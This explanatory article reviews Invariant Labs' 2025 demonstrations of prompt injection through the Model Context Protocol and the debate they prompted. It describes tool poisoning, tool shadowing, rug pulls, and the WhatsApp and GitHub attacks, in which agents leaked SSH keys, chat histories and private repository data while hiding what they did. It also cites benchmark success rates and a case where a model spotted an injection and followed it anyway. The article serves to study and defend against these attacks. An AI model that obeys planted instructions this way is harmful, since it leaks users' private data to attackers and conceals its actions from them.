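# How developers and commentators responded to Invariant Labs' 2025 security findings on the Model Context Protocol

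## What did Invariant Labs report about MCP in 2025?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. In April and May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a series of demonstrations in which AI agents using MCP passed their users' private data to an attacker. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to read a file or send an email, and chooses which one to call next. Invariant's researchers described their findings as critical vulnerabilities. The developer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that the cause was a weakness of language models that people had known about for more than two years, not the protocol itself.

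### How a tool description reaches the model

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had been writing for every new data source. An MCP client is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and it gives its language model access to tools. An MCP server is the program that provides the tools. Willison pointed out that the word "server" can mislead, because people install and run most MCP servers on their own computers.

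When a client connects to a server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs, and the client copies all this into the text the model works from. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and writes the inputs, and the client forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the same text. The official specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), allows a server to change its list of tools after the client has connected. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

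The arrangement is risky because of how language models handle text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored values, and programmers can enforce the difference. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has fetched as one run of text, with no such division, and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may well get approved.

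In a prompt injection attack like this one, a model reads text from an untrusted source and follows it as an instruction. The attack is "indirect" when the text arrives in content that the system fetches, such as the CV, so the attacker never needs access to the system.

### The notice of 1 April

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection placed in a tool description. The model reads the whole description, but the user usually sees a shortened version or nothing. In a separate account of the same experiments on a personal site, Beurer-Kellner wrote that the attack works because clients paste tool descriptions into the prompt, where they act as instructions, while people treat them as passive labels. Most clients also join the descriptions from every server into a single prompt, so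 a sentence in one description can affect everything the agent does.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's first experiment used a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also took a free-text note, which the addition didn't need. Its description contained instructions for the model to read certain files first, copy their contents into the note, and talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning what it had done. The researchers loaded the tool into Cursor and asked for a sum. The agent read Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for a user's other servers, and the user's SSH key, which is used to log in to remote machines. It then sent both to the malicious server as an ordinary input.

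Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a summarised tool name, and the key was not visible even in the expanded view.

The two published versions of this experiment differ in one detail. The code on Beurer-Kellner's own site targets the public SSH key, which is not secret, while the code in the company's notice targets the private key. Losing the configuration file would have been serious in either case. Invariant's sample tool did nothing with the stolen text it received and only returned the sum. Willison's simplified version adds a line that posts the note to an outside address, which a real attacker would need to do if the server ran on the victim's own machine.

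For the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that again offered an adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that the email tool had to send all messages to a certain address, supposedly for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the message to the attacker's address. The agent never mentioned the change in its replies, and it appeared only in the inputs to the tool call. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, meaning that one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The attack works once the user connects to the malicious server, even if they never call its tool.

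Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also described a "rug pull", in which a server offers a harmless description, waits for the user to approve it, and changes it later. This could work even on users who would refuse to install a tool with a harmful description. They compared the rug pull to a known problem with public software libraries such as the Python Package Index, where an attacker can publish a package and add harmful code in a later version.

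Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full tool description and mark which parts the model sees. It also recommended that clients pin tools by recording the approved version and checking for later changes. Its third proposal was to set stricter limits on data flow between servers, for which it recommended its own software. In his personal account, Beurer-Kellner also suggested that future protocols define what a tool can do in a structured form, so that less would depend on how a model interprets free text.

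### WhatsApp, with and without a malicious server

Six days later, the same two authors combined shadowing with a rug pull in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent had access to a trusted server that reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second server controlled by the attacker. The attacker's server first offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. On its second launch, it replaced the tool's description with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier chats. The agent followed them. Sandboxing the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the agent sent the stolen history through WhatsApp itself and never called the attacker's tool.

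Here too, the user had to confirm the message before it was sent. The confirmation box showed a short greeting and an unfamiliar phone number. The rest of the message was far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more text.

On 9 April Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the target's WhatsApp number and send a message. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed its instructions and leaked the phone numbers of the user's contacts. This attack was harder to carry out, because the text that had worked in a tool description failed in a chat message until they rewrote it to imitate the end of a data record. They suspected that models give less weight to tool outputs than to tool descriptions. They also wrote that indirect prompt injections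 "are not new", and that the spread of MCP had made them easier to exploit.

### The GitHub demonstration of 26 May

The best-known demonstration is of the second type, in which every tool is trustworthy. Marco Milanta, a research engineer at Invariant Labs, and Beurer-Kellner, its chief technology officer, wrote the company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes an attack on the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code in repositories. They used the Claude Desktop client with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and set up a demonstration account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones.

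1. The attacker files an issue (a bug report or request) on the public repository, as GitHub allows anyone to do. It reads like a suggestion that the project's author deserves more recognition, and it asks for details drawn from all of the author's repositories.
2. The owner asks Claude to look at the issues in the Pacman project and address them. The wording, which AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) preserves, is entirely harmless and mentions no private repository.
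3. The agent fetches the issues through the GitHub server, and the planted text enters the material the model is working from.
4. The agent follows it and reads the private repositories. It can do this because the server acts with the owner's own account.
5. The agent writes what it has found into a proposed change to the public project, known as a pull request.

The leak happens even if the owner does not accept the change. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained that the private details appear in a pull request, which everyone can read on a public repository, and do not go straight into the project's front page. This pull request contained the names of private repositories, the fictional owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

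Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner had several chances to stop the sequence. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner answered that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. They did not say whether that setting was on during their test or give a figure for how many users choose it. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* still accepted their point about attention, saying that a confirmation prompt protects people only if they check the details each time, which becomes a burden with heavy use.

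Invariant Labs called this pattern a "toxic agent flow", a harmful sequence of tool calls that an indirect prompt injection triggers. Unlike in tool poisoning, nobody has tampered with a tool. Within days, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described the same case as a "lethal trifecta", because a single server gave the agent access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

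Milanta and Beurer-Kellner opened by announcing a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server. Further down, however, they wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that the problem was architectural, so GitHub could not fix it alone by patching the server. The second description fits their experiment better, since each component worked as designed. In line with it, they advised giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, enforcing a rule such as one repository per session, and monitoring the agent's tool calls.

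### What the demonstrations establish

All of this is evidence that the attacks can work. Invariant published the attack texts with screenshots, and for the GitHub case a full record of the agent's actions, so other people could check and repeat the tests. But neither the April notice nor the GitHub report gives a success rate or the number of attempts. Invariant's claims also went beyond its tests. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but both experiments in their notice used Cursor. The GitHub report extends its conclusion to any agent that uses the GitHub server, whatever the model, based on one model in one client. The wider claims are plausible given how models read text, but they were extrapolations when Invariant made them.

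Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later measured how often tool poisoning succeeds. In *MCPTox*, they ran 1,348 test cases, built around 45 real MCP servers, on 20 model configurations. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Even the model that refused most often gave outright refusals in less than 3% of cases. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instruction, which closely resembles Invariant's shadowing experiment. The tests had no user to approve or refuse calls, so the figures measure how often a model follows the planted instruction, and a careful user of a real client would lose data less often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may not hold for those in use in late 2026.

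Wang and colleagues also found that attack texts written for tool results almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer had already had the same difficulty in the other direction with WhatsApp. An attacker has to tailor the text to the place where the model will read it.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients with four kinds of tool poisoning. One attack hid stolen credentials in an extra input with the same name as the one in Invariant's adding tool. Five of the clients had no static validation, meaning that they did not check the text of a tool's description before passing it to the model. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval dialog contained every input, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. Invariant had exploited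 much the same weakness in Cursor a year earlier, so the problem was not limited to that editor.

### Invariant's commercial interest

Invariant sold protection against the attacks it was publicising. The April notice recommends the company's software by name and ends by inviting readers to work with the company. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, launched a scanner for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls, citing their own two reports as the reason people needed it. The GitHub report promotes the company more heavily. It credits the discovery to Invariant's automated analyser, uses the company's Guardrails product to write its sample rule, and invites readers to join an early access programme. DevClass noted the promotion at the time and added that such tools were not a complete fix.

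This is a reason to be cautious about the word "critical" and the recommended remedies, but much less of a reason to doubt the demonstrations, which anyone with Cursor or Claude Desktop could try.

On 24 June 2025, four weeks after the GitHub report, the security company Snyk (2025) announced that it had bought Invariant, and credited the firm with discovering and naming both tool poisoning and MCP rug pulls. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported the same day that the price was undisclosed and that Invariant had been spun off from the university ETH Zurich in 2024. Fischer, Invariant's chief executive and a co-founder, did later write about toxic flows. On 29 July, he, Beurer-Kellner and Milanta published a method for finding such flows before an attacker does (Invariant Labs, 2025). Invariant was by then a research division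 of Snyk. The method maps which tools an agent could call in sequence and flags the sequences that could leak private data. MCP-Scan included a preview of it.

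## Were these new flaws or ordinary prompt injection?

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer described tool poisoning in two ways in Invariant Labs' April notice. They first announced "a critical vulnerability" in MCP, but a few paragraphs later they classed tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, a weakness that developers had been discussing since 2022. In their conclusion they returned to the stronger language and asked for changes to the protocol, the servers and the clients. The opening of Invariant Labs' May report differs from its account of GitHub's code in a similar way.

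Invariant's findings can be both vulnerabilities and ordinary prompt injection if "vulnerability" includes a weakness in how several sound parts fit together. A known kind of attack can also use a route that nobody was guarding. Beurer-Kellner made roughly this narrower claim on his personal site, where he called tool descriptions a powerful but underappreciated route for prompt injection. That claim holds up well, and critics objected mainly to the wording around it, which put the fault in MCP.

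Two outlets that covered the GitHub case took the milder reading. DevClass reported that everything was "working as designed", but rated the attack as easy to carry out and potentially very harmful. Heise online also found no bug in GitHub's server, and wrote that the attack required the user to be somewhat reckless, which it thought realistic. It still blamed MCP for ignoring security, citing session identifiers in web addresses and poor rules for authentication. Those complaints may have been fair at the time, but they have little to do with this attack. The agent already had the owner's permission to use the account, so a stricter login would not have stopped it.

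### Willison's argument and the lethal trifecta

In his post of 9 April, Willison first set aside the problems he thought developers could solve. Some MCP servers passed unchecked text to the computer's command line, an old programming mistake with a known fix. Clients could prevent rug pulls by showing users each tool description and alerting them when it changed. He argued that the remaining problem arises whenever a developer gives a model tools and also lets it read text from people who may be hostile, and is not inherent to MCP. His example was a hostile WhatsApp message from a stranger, a case that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added to their own report the same day.

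Willison did not think this made the problem minor, because developers still had no convincing defence. He wrote of tool use in general, "I have no idea how to make it universally safe."

On 26 May, Willison described the GitHub attack as exactly the kind he had meant. He had mainly worried about people combining several MCP servers to form the lethal trifecta, but GitHub's server supplied all three parts on its own. The agent could open the owner's private repositories, read issues that anyone can file, and write public pull requests. In June, he explained the trifecta at length in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

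The theft requires the attacker's text to instruct the agent, private data to steal, and a way to send that data out, so removing any one of the three stops it. The trifecta only covers theft, however. An agent that cannot send anything out could still follow a planted instruction to delete files.

Willison's history of earlier cases is good evidence that the weakness did not begin with MCP. He listed fourteen products in which researchers had shown this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Eleven of the cases came before Anthropic released MCP. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through.

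MCP makes that remedy harder to apply because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can block the ways data can leave its own product, but it can't control what a user connects next. Sometimes a single server is enough to create the problem, and Willison later reported the same pattern in servers from Atlassian and Supabase. In the Supabase case, an attacker could file a support ticket with instructions for a developer's agent to copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket. Setting that server to read-only would prevent the agent from sending the tokens out this way.

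### What MCP adds

The security researcher Johann Rehberger similarly argued in Embrace The Red's *MCP* (2025) that every method of giving a model tools is open to prompt injection. He demonstrated this on ChatGPT with a tool description in OpenAPI, an older standard for describing web services. In his view, MCP differs mainly in being dynamic, meaning that a client finds out what a server offers while it is running. Like Invariant, he found that a server can influence the conversation even if the model never calls its tools.

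Rehberger also showed a weakness in Invariant's advice to let users see full tool descriptions. He hid instructions in a description using invisible Unicode characters. Even a user who opened the full description in Claude Desktop saw nothing odd, but Claude followed the hidden instructions. Rehberger had reported more than a year earlier that Claude followed instructions written this way, and Anthropic had not considered it a security vulnerability. Showing the full description therefore helps only if the client also reveals or removes invisible characters.

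Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) called the same kind of attack "line jumping" and described it as an architectural flaw because a malicious description can influence the model before the usual security checks are in place. That is a real weakness in how clients use MCP, but Rehberger's ChatGPT example suggests that the architectural flaw extends beyond MCP.

Some later researchers treated tool poisoning as a separate category. *MCP-ITP* (2026) classes it as a form of indirect prompt injection but also as a separate and more challenging threat, because Wang and colleagues found that attack texts written for tool results mostly fail in tool descriptions. This is a reason to test the two kinds of attack separately, but it does not show that they have different causes, since in both cases the model treats someone else's text as an instruction.

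In *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the risk of prompt injection, which they did not claim was new. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models, once through MCP and once with equivalent tools that the agent called directly.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% |
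| Instructions in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attack spreading from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

If these figures are right, MCP doubled the overall success rate, and Willison's statement that the problem is not inherent to the protocol leaves out something important. The third row is easy to believe, because MCP sets no boundaries between servers. The first two are more puzzling, because Maloyan and Namiot used the same attack texts, tools and prompting strategy in both conditions, so the model should have been reading much the same thing. It would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison, ideally with newer models, since all three they tested date from 2024.

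*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) compared 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, but that total includes cases where the agent only issued the attacker's tool call. Theft of a secret was confirmed in just under 3% of all tests. The choice of framework usually mattered little, and nine of the twelve had success rates between 23% and 26%. Success rates varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the planted text as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

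Every model in that study received the poisoned text through the same protocol, so the more than hundredfold difference between them fits Willison's view that the underlying weakness is in the model. It also means that his pessimism of April 2025 needs some updating. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's newest models in the coding tool Claude Code. The models were running in auto mode, which decides whether to allow an action without asking the user. He hoped the result was right but wanted more independent confirmation. He also didn't see how auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's test instructions tell the agent to download and run a second, malicious package.

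Companies still disagreed with researchers about whether any of this was a vulnerability. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five.

### Objections on Hacker News

Programmers argued about both sets of findings on the discussion site Hacker News. The comments are mostly anonymous and are weak evidence of how common each view was, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

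In the April 2025 thread on *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, one commenter wrote that a malicious MCP server doesn't need to trick a model into reading the user's SSH key, because it runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions and can read the key itself. On this view, installing a bad server is no different from installing a bad code editor extension. Others replied that many servers run remotely and can't access the user's files unless the agent sends them. They also pointed out that tool poisoning lets the provider of one tool make the agent use another.

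The replies rebut the general objection, but the commenter was right about Invariant's first experiment. According to one reply, the server in that experiment was not local, but Beurer-Kellner's own account describes "a small local MCP server". A local program could have taken the key without a model's help. The attack gains the most when the server is remote or sandboxed, because the agent then has access that the server lacks. The objection does not apply to the GitHub attack, which involved no malicious server. In the thread, Beurer-Kellner partly conceded the point about local servers, saying that package managers should vet them, but he said the real problem was tool shadowing.

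The main objection in the May thread on the GitHub report was that the access token, the credential that lets an agent act on a user's account, was too broad. GitHub lets users limit a token to a single repository, and an agent with such a token could not have read the private projects. Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Another commenter imagined a user looking at GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions, giving up, and creating a token with access to everything.

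These replies explain why users take the risk, but they do not refute the objection. A narrower token would have prevented this leak, and Invariant had recommended limiting access in the same way.

A more dismissive commenter called the danger obvious and said standard security practice made the solution trivial. Willison replied that he didn't think it was obvious to people at all, and asked which standard practice would help. His first point has some support in the thread, where one participant insisted that the scenario contained no attacker. Another commenter gave a reasonable answer to his question, suggesting that the agent get as few permissions as possible.

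That answer works for GitHub because the attacker's text and the private data were in different repositories, but it works much less well for an assistant that handles email. In an example from Willison's June post, an attacker emails the assistant asking it to forward the user's password reset messages. Limiting the assistant to one mailbox would not help, because the attacker's message and the password resets are both in it.

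Others dismissed the GitHub report as publicity. One commenter saw clever prompt injection and "viral" marketing, but nothing new about MCP itself. Beurer-Kellner defended the report as an educational resource, and in the same comment linked to Invariant's Guardrails product. The criticism of the headline is fair, particularly since Invariant had already conceded in its WhatsApp report that such injections were not new. But a known method can still expose private data, and many users had connected agents to GitHub without considering this attack. The sales pitch deserves more suspicion than the demonstration. Willison was wary of guardrail products in general, because vendors often advertise catching 95% of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

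### SQL injection or a confused deputy?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Both attacks work because a program mixes trusted and untrusted text. DevClass made the same comparison in its GitHub story and added that prompt injection is harder to prevent.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, but engineers who believe the two problems are alike may look for one or buy a product that claims to provide it.

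In the April thread, one commenter asked for this kind of fix, an "ironclad distinction" between the user's instructions and text from outside. Beurer-Kellner replied that an agent cannot ignore every outside instruction. If a user asks it to install a software library, for example, it has to follow the steps in the library's documentation. The commenter answered that the agent should treat those steps as information about how to reach the user's goal, and refuse any step unrelated to that goal. That would be sensible behavior, but it relies on the model's judgement, which the attacker is trying to mislead. In the May thread, Fischer, apparently writing as "marcfisc", was similarly doubtful about training models to make this distinction.

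David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The GitHub case fits this description closely, because the stranger who filed the issue could not open the private repositories but got the agent, which had access, to open them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should concentrate on limiting the damage.

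Giving the agent only the user's own permissions, as one commenter in the May thread proposed, would not have helped, because the agent already had exactly those permissions and they included access to the private repositories. David C cites a better rule from an online conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's level of privilege. After reading a stranger's issue, the agent could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not access the private repositories.

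Limiting the agent in this way makes it less useful. DevClass described a related proposal for GitHub's server, an optional filter that would show the agent only contributions from people who already had permission to change the code. The filter would block the attack, but it would probably also hide many useful bug reports submitted by outsiders. The SQL comparison explains well how the attack begins, but the confused deputy comparison is more helpful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do.

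### Who described rug pulls and shadowing first?

In his April post, Willison credited Invariant Labs with describing tool poisoning. He took his descriptions of the rug pull and tool shadowing from Elena Cross's article *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, published a few days earlier. Cross named Invariant as the source for tool poisoning but did not mention the company in the passages on the other two. When the article appeared on Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner commented that Invariant had originally described all three.

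The dates support him. The 1 April notice uses both terms and includes an experiment on shadowing. In that comment, Beurer-Kellner called himself the author of the notice, although the notice also lists Fischer. Some commenters suspected that AI had written Cross's article to promote ScanMCP.com, a scanner the article recommends. They pointed to its style and to a newly created account. This is weak evidence, and whether AI wrote the article doesn't affect who published first.

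Credit for the attacks remained unclear in later research. In their list of attack types, Shaikh and Montaruli cite Invariant for tool poisoning, but for rug pulls and shadowing they cite a paper that proposes a defence against rug pulls. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer have a good claim to having named and described both attacks for MCP, though they did not say they had invented the idea behind the rug pull.

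## Can the protocol itself prevent these attacks?

In April 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer thought the protocol could help prevent these attacks. Their Invariant Labs notice called for fixes "at the protocol, server, and client level". Eight weeks later, in their Invariant Labs report on the GitHub attack, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner wrote that the fix had to come instead from the agent system, meaning the client and the software around the model. They asked for rules on where data may flow.

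Much of the difference comes from how the two attacks work. A poisoned tool description arrives in a field that MCP defines, so the standard's writers can at least make rules about that field. In the GitHub attack, the malicious instructions were in an issue, which is ordinary content that MCP delivered correctly.

Any protocol also has limits. It can specify what a server must send and how a client should behave, but the messages don't reveal whether the client showed its user a warning.

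### Asking the user to approve each call

The specification recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends that clients show which tools the model can use, signal when a tool runs, and ask for confirmation. These recommendations all use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. In April 2025 Willison suggested that developers treat these SHOULDs as MUSTs.

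The stricter wording would probably not have stopped Invariant's attacks. Cursor asked users to confirm tool calls, but its dialog hid the stolen data. Even if a dialog shows all the data, users can miss an attack. In the *MCPTox* tests by Wang and colleagues, the most successful type of attack kept the tool call the user intended but changed one input, such as the recipient of an email. It worked 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two types that made the agent call a different tool. A user who had asked to send an email would have to notice the wrong address in the confirmation request.

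*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions, and that users who find approval prompts annoying stop reading them. One of its examples is a coding agent that asks before it downloads a package. An attacker who controls the agent can avoid the question by having it add a line to the code that requires a malicious package. When the program fails to compile, the user may install the package themselves, without the agent ever asking. Users who are asked about everything learn to click "Always Allow", so approval is most useful for a few consequential actions.

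Willison (2025) later argued, in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, that MCP encourages people to mix servers and so leaves them to work out which combinations form the lethal trifecta. He did not think this was reasonable to ask of them. Users have to make this judgement before any tool runs, and it is arguably harder than approving a single call, because each server can look harmless alone.

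### What tool annotations can do

The maintainers' fullest answer appeared on the Model Context Protocol blog on 16 March 2026. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, discussed the optional labels by which a server describes how its tools behave. These labels were not a response to Invariant, since they entered the specification on 26 March 2025, six days before the April notice. Four of them describe behaviour:

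| Annotation | What "true" means | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify anything | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy data and might bring in text from unknown sources. However, many servers omit the labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

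When contributors first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A malicious server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint that clients are not to trust unless they trust the server. Shaikh and Montaruli later found that annotations can also carry an attack. In their tests, 24.3% of attacks that used annotations succeeded, slightly above the rate for all attacks.

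Hungerford and colleagues answered Spahr-Summers by separating hints from contracts. A hint helps a client decide something and can be useful even if some servers get it wrong, but a contract has to be true, so something other than the annotation must enforce it. For example, a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a company's own server. If the company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, it should use network controls or a sandbox. This answer is sensible, but it amounts to conceding that annotations offer almost no protection against a dishonest server.

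They are more promising for the GitHub attack, where the server was not malicious. Hungerford and colleagues argued that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single tool. A tool that searches email may be safe until the agent also has a tool that posts to the web. In one attack they cite, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. If a client had information about what each tool can read and send, it could warn the user about such a combination.

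The four existing hints don't tell the client enough to do this. None of them marks private data, and openWorldHint covers both reading data from outside and sending data out. A version of the post dated 13 March (Model Context Protocol, 2026) described a possible "egressHint" that would mark tools able to send data out.

Clients also made little use of the hints they had. According to Hungerford and colleagues, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on. Most clients treated installing a server as proof that the user trusted it.

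### The proposal to label data

Another proposal, SEP-1913, would go further by labelling the data that tools return. Sam Morrow of GitHub, a co-author of the March post, wrote it with Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to the Model Context Protocol description, a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and the record of where its content came from would grow as the agent read more.

In the GitHub attack, fetching the issue would have marked the session as containing untrusted text, and opening a private repository would have marked the session as sensitive. The client could then have refused to create a public pull request. GitHub already records which repositories are private and who wrote each issue, so its server could supply accurate labels, but the client would still have to act on them.

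By December 2026 trust and sensitivity labels were still only a proposal, SEP-1913. The protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is under informal review. Formal review, acceptance and a finished reference implementation come later. SEP-1913 was a draft when the Tool Annotations Interest Group adopted its charter in April 2026, and the protocol's site still listed it as one in July. In late November, the group's page still listed the labels among the proposals under discussion. The group had not settled whether tool responses should carry annotations at all, and it can only make recommendations.

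### Five remedies against three attacks

Clients can restrict a session without waiting for official labels. In the May 2025 Hacker News thread on the Invariant Labs report, one commenter proposed never giving an agent more than two parts of the trifecta in one session. Another wanted clients to mark a session as "tainted" once a tool had read private data, and then block any output to public places.

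Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, recommended a similar scheme by Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can do something that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent avoids mixing red and blue tools. Kellogg used a language model to help label about 200 tools. The agent's developer chooses the colours, so a malicious server cannot declare itself safe. The labels fit in a field that MCP already provides for custom data, but a client would ignore them unless its developers added support.

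Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended pinning in April. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition, a short code that changes if any character changes. The next time the server sends the definition, the client computes the hash again and blocks the tool or alerts the user if the hashes differ. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so the user has to decide again whether to approve the tool.

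The table compares these remedies on the three main attacks.

| Remedy | Description poisoned from the start | Rug pull | Malicious GitHub issue | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing full descriptions | Helps if the user reads and understands the text | Helps only if the client shows the new text | No effect | Client |
| Pinning | No effect, because the client pins the poisoned text | Blocks or flags the change | No effect | Client |
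| Annotations | Little help, because the server can lie | Little help, for the same reason | Could help if the labels are accurate and detailed enough | Client, using the server's labels |
| Restricting a session after it reads untrusted content | Helps only if the client treats descriptions as untrusted | Same | Stops the leak if the client blocks private reads or public posts | Client |
| Narrowly scoped credentials | Limits access to online accounts, but not to local files | Same | Stops the leak if the token excludes private repositories | The service that issues the credential |

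No single remedy handles all three attacks. Pinning a tool's definition is the most reliable defence against later changes to that definition, since it doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on the user spotting a changed sentence. But a server can keep the same definition and change what its code does or what its tools return, so Invariant also advised pinning the version of the server itself.

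Instructions planted in tool descriptions are the hardest of these attacks to prevent. Few users will read every description, so Beurer-Kellner argued on his own site that descriptions need sanitising and auditing like any other untrusted input. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple version of this, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Of the 12 set-ups they examined, none checked descriptions for planted instructions or compared a new description with the old one.

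The model reads tool descriptions before it starts on the user's request, so a client that treated all descriptions as hostile would have to restrict every session from the beginning.

MCP's maintainers could write the first four remedies into the specification as requirements. This would be worthwhile because it would give developers a common target and users fair grounds to complain about a client that fell short. But a requirement to pin tools protects users only if their client compares the hashes. For credentials, the protocol can define how a client requests limited access, but GitHub decides how finely to divide its permissions and the user decides which to grant.

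### Would better models remove the need?

Most of these remedies would matter much less if models reliably ignored planted instructions. In the May thread, one commenter suggested marking untrusted text and training models to disregard any instructions in it. "marcfisc", apparently Fischer, replied that people had already explored such ideas. He added that OpenAI had proposed training models to trust tool outputs less than user instructions, and that this "also doesn't work against these attacks".

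Fischer gave no figures, but the evidence available in 2025 supported him. Invariant's attack had just succeeded against Claude 4 Opus. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reported that tool outputs could also mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, even though the code editor VS Code sends them separately from the user's requests. Labeling text in the message format therefore helps only if the model has learned to act on the label.

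*MCPTox* gave little reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem, because it found that they were often easier to attack. Wang and colleagues attributed this to better instruction-following. Turning on reasoning mode in the small model Qwen3-8b raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

In January 2026, *MCP-ITP* showed that attackers could also automate writing poisoned descriptions. One model drafts a description, a second checks whether it looks malicious, and a third tests whether it makes an agent call the wrong tool. The first model then revises its draft. The highest success rate was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2% for hand-written attacks from *MCPTox*. That baseline is odd because Wang and colleagues had recorded rates below 7% for the same model and type of attack. The rise from 59.5% to 82.9% on o1-mini is probably a better guide. Both models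 are old, so the study is better evidence that tailoring an attack helps than of the current level of risk.

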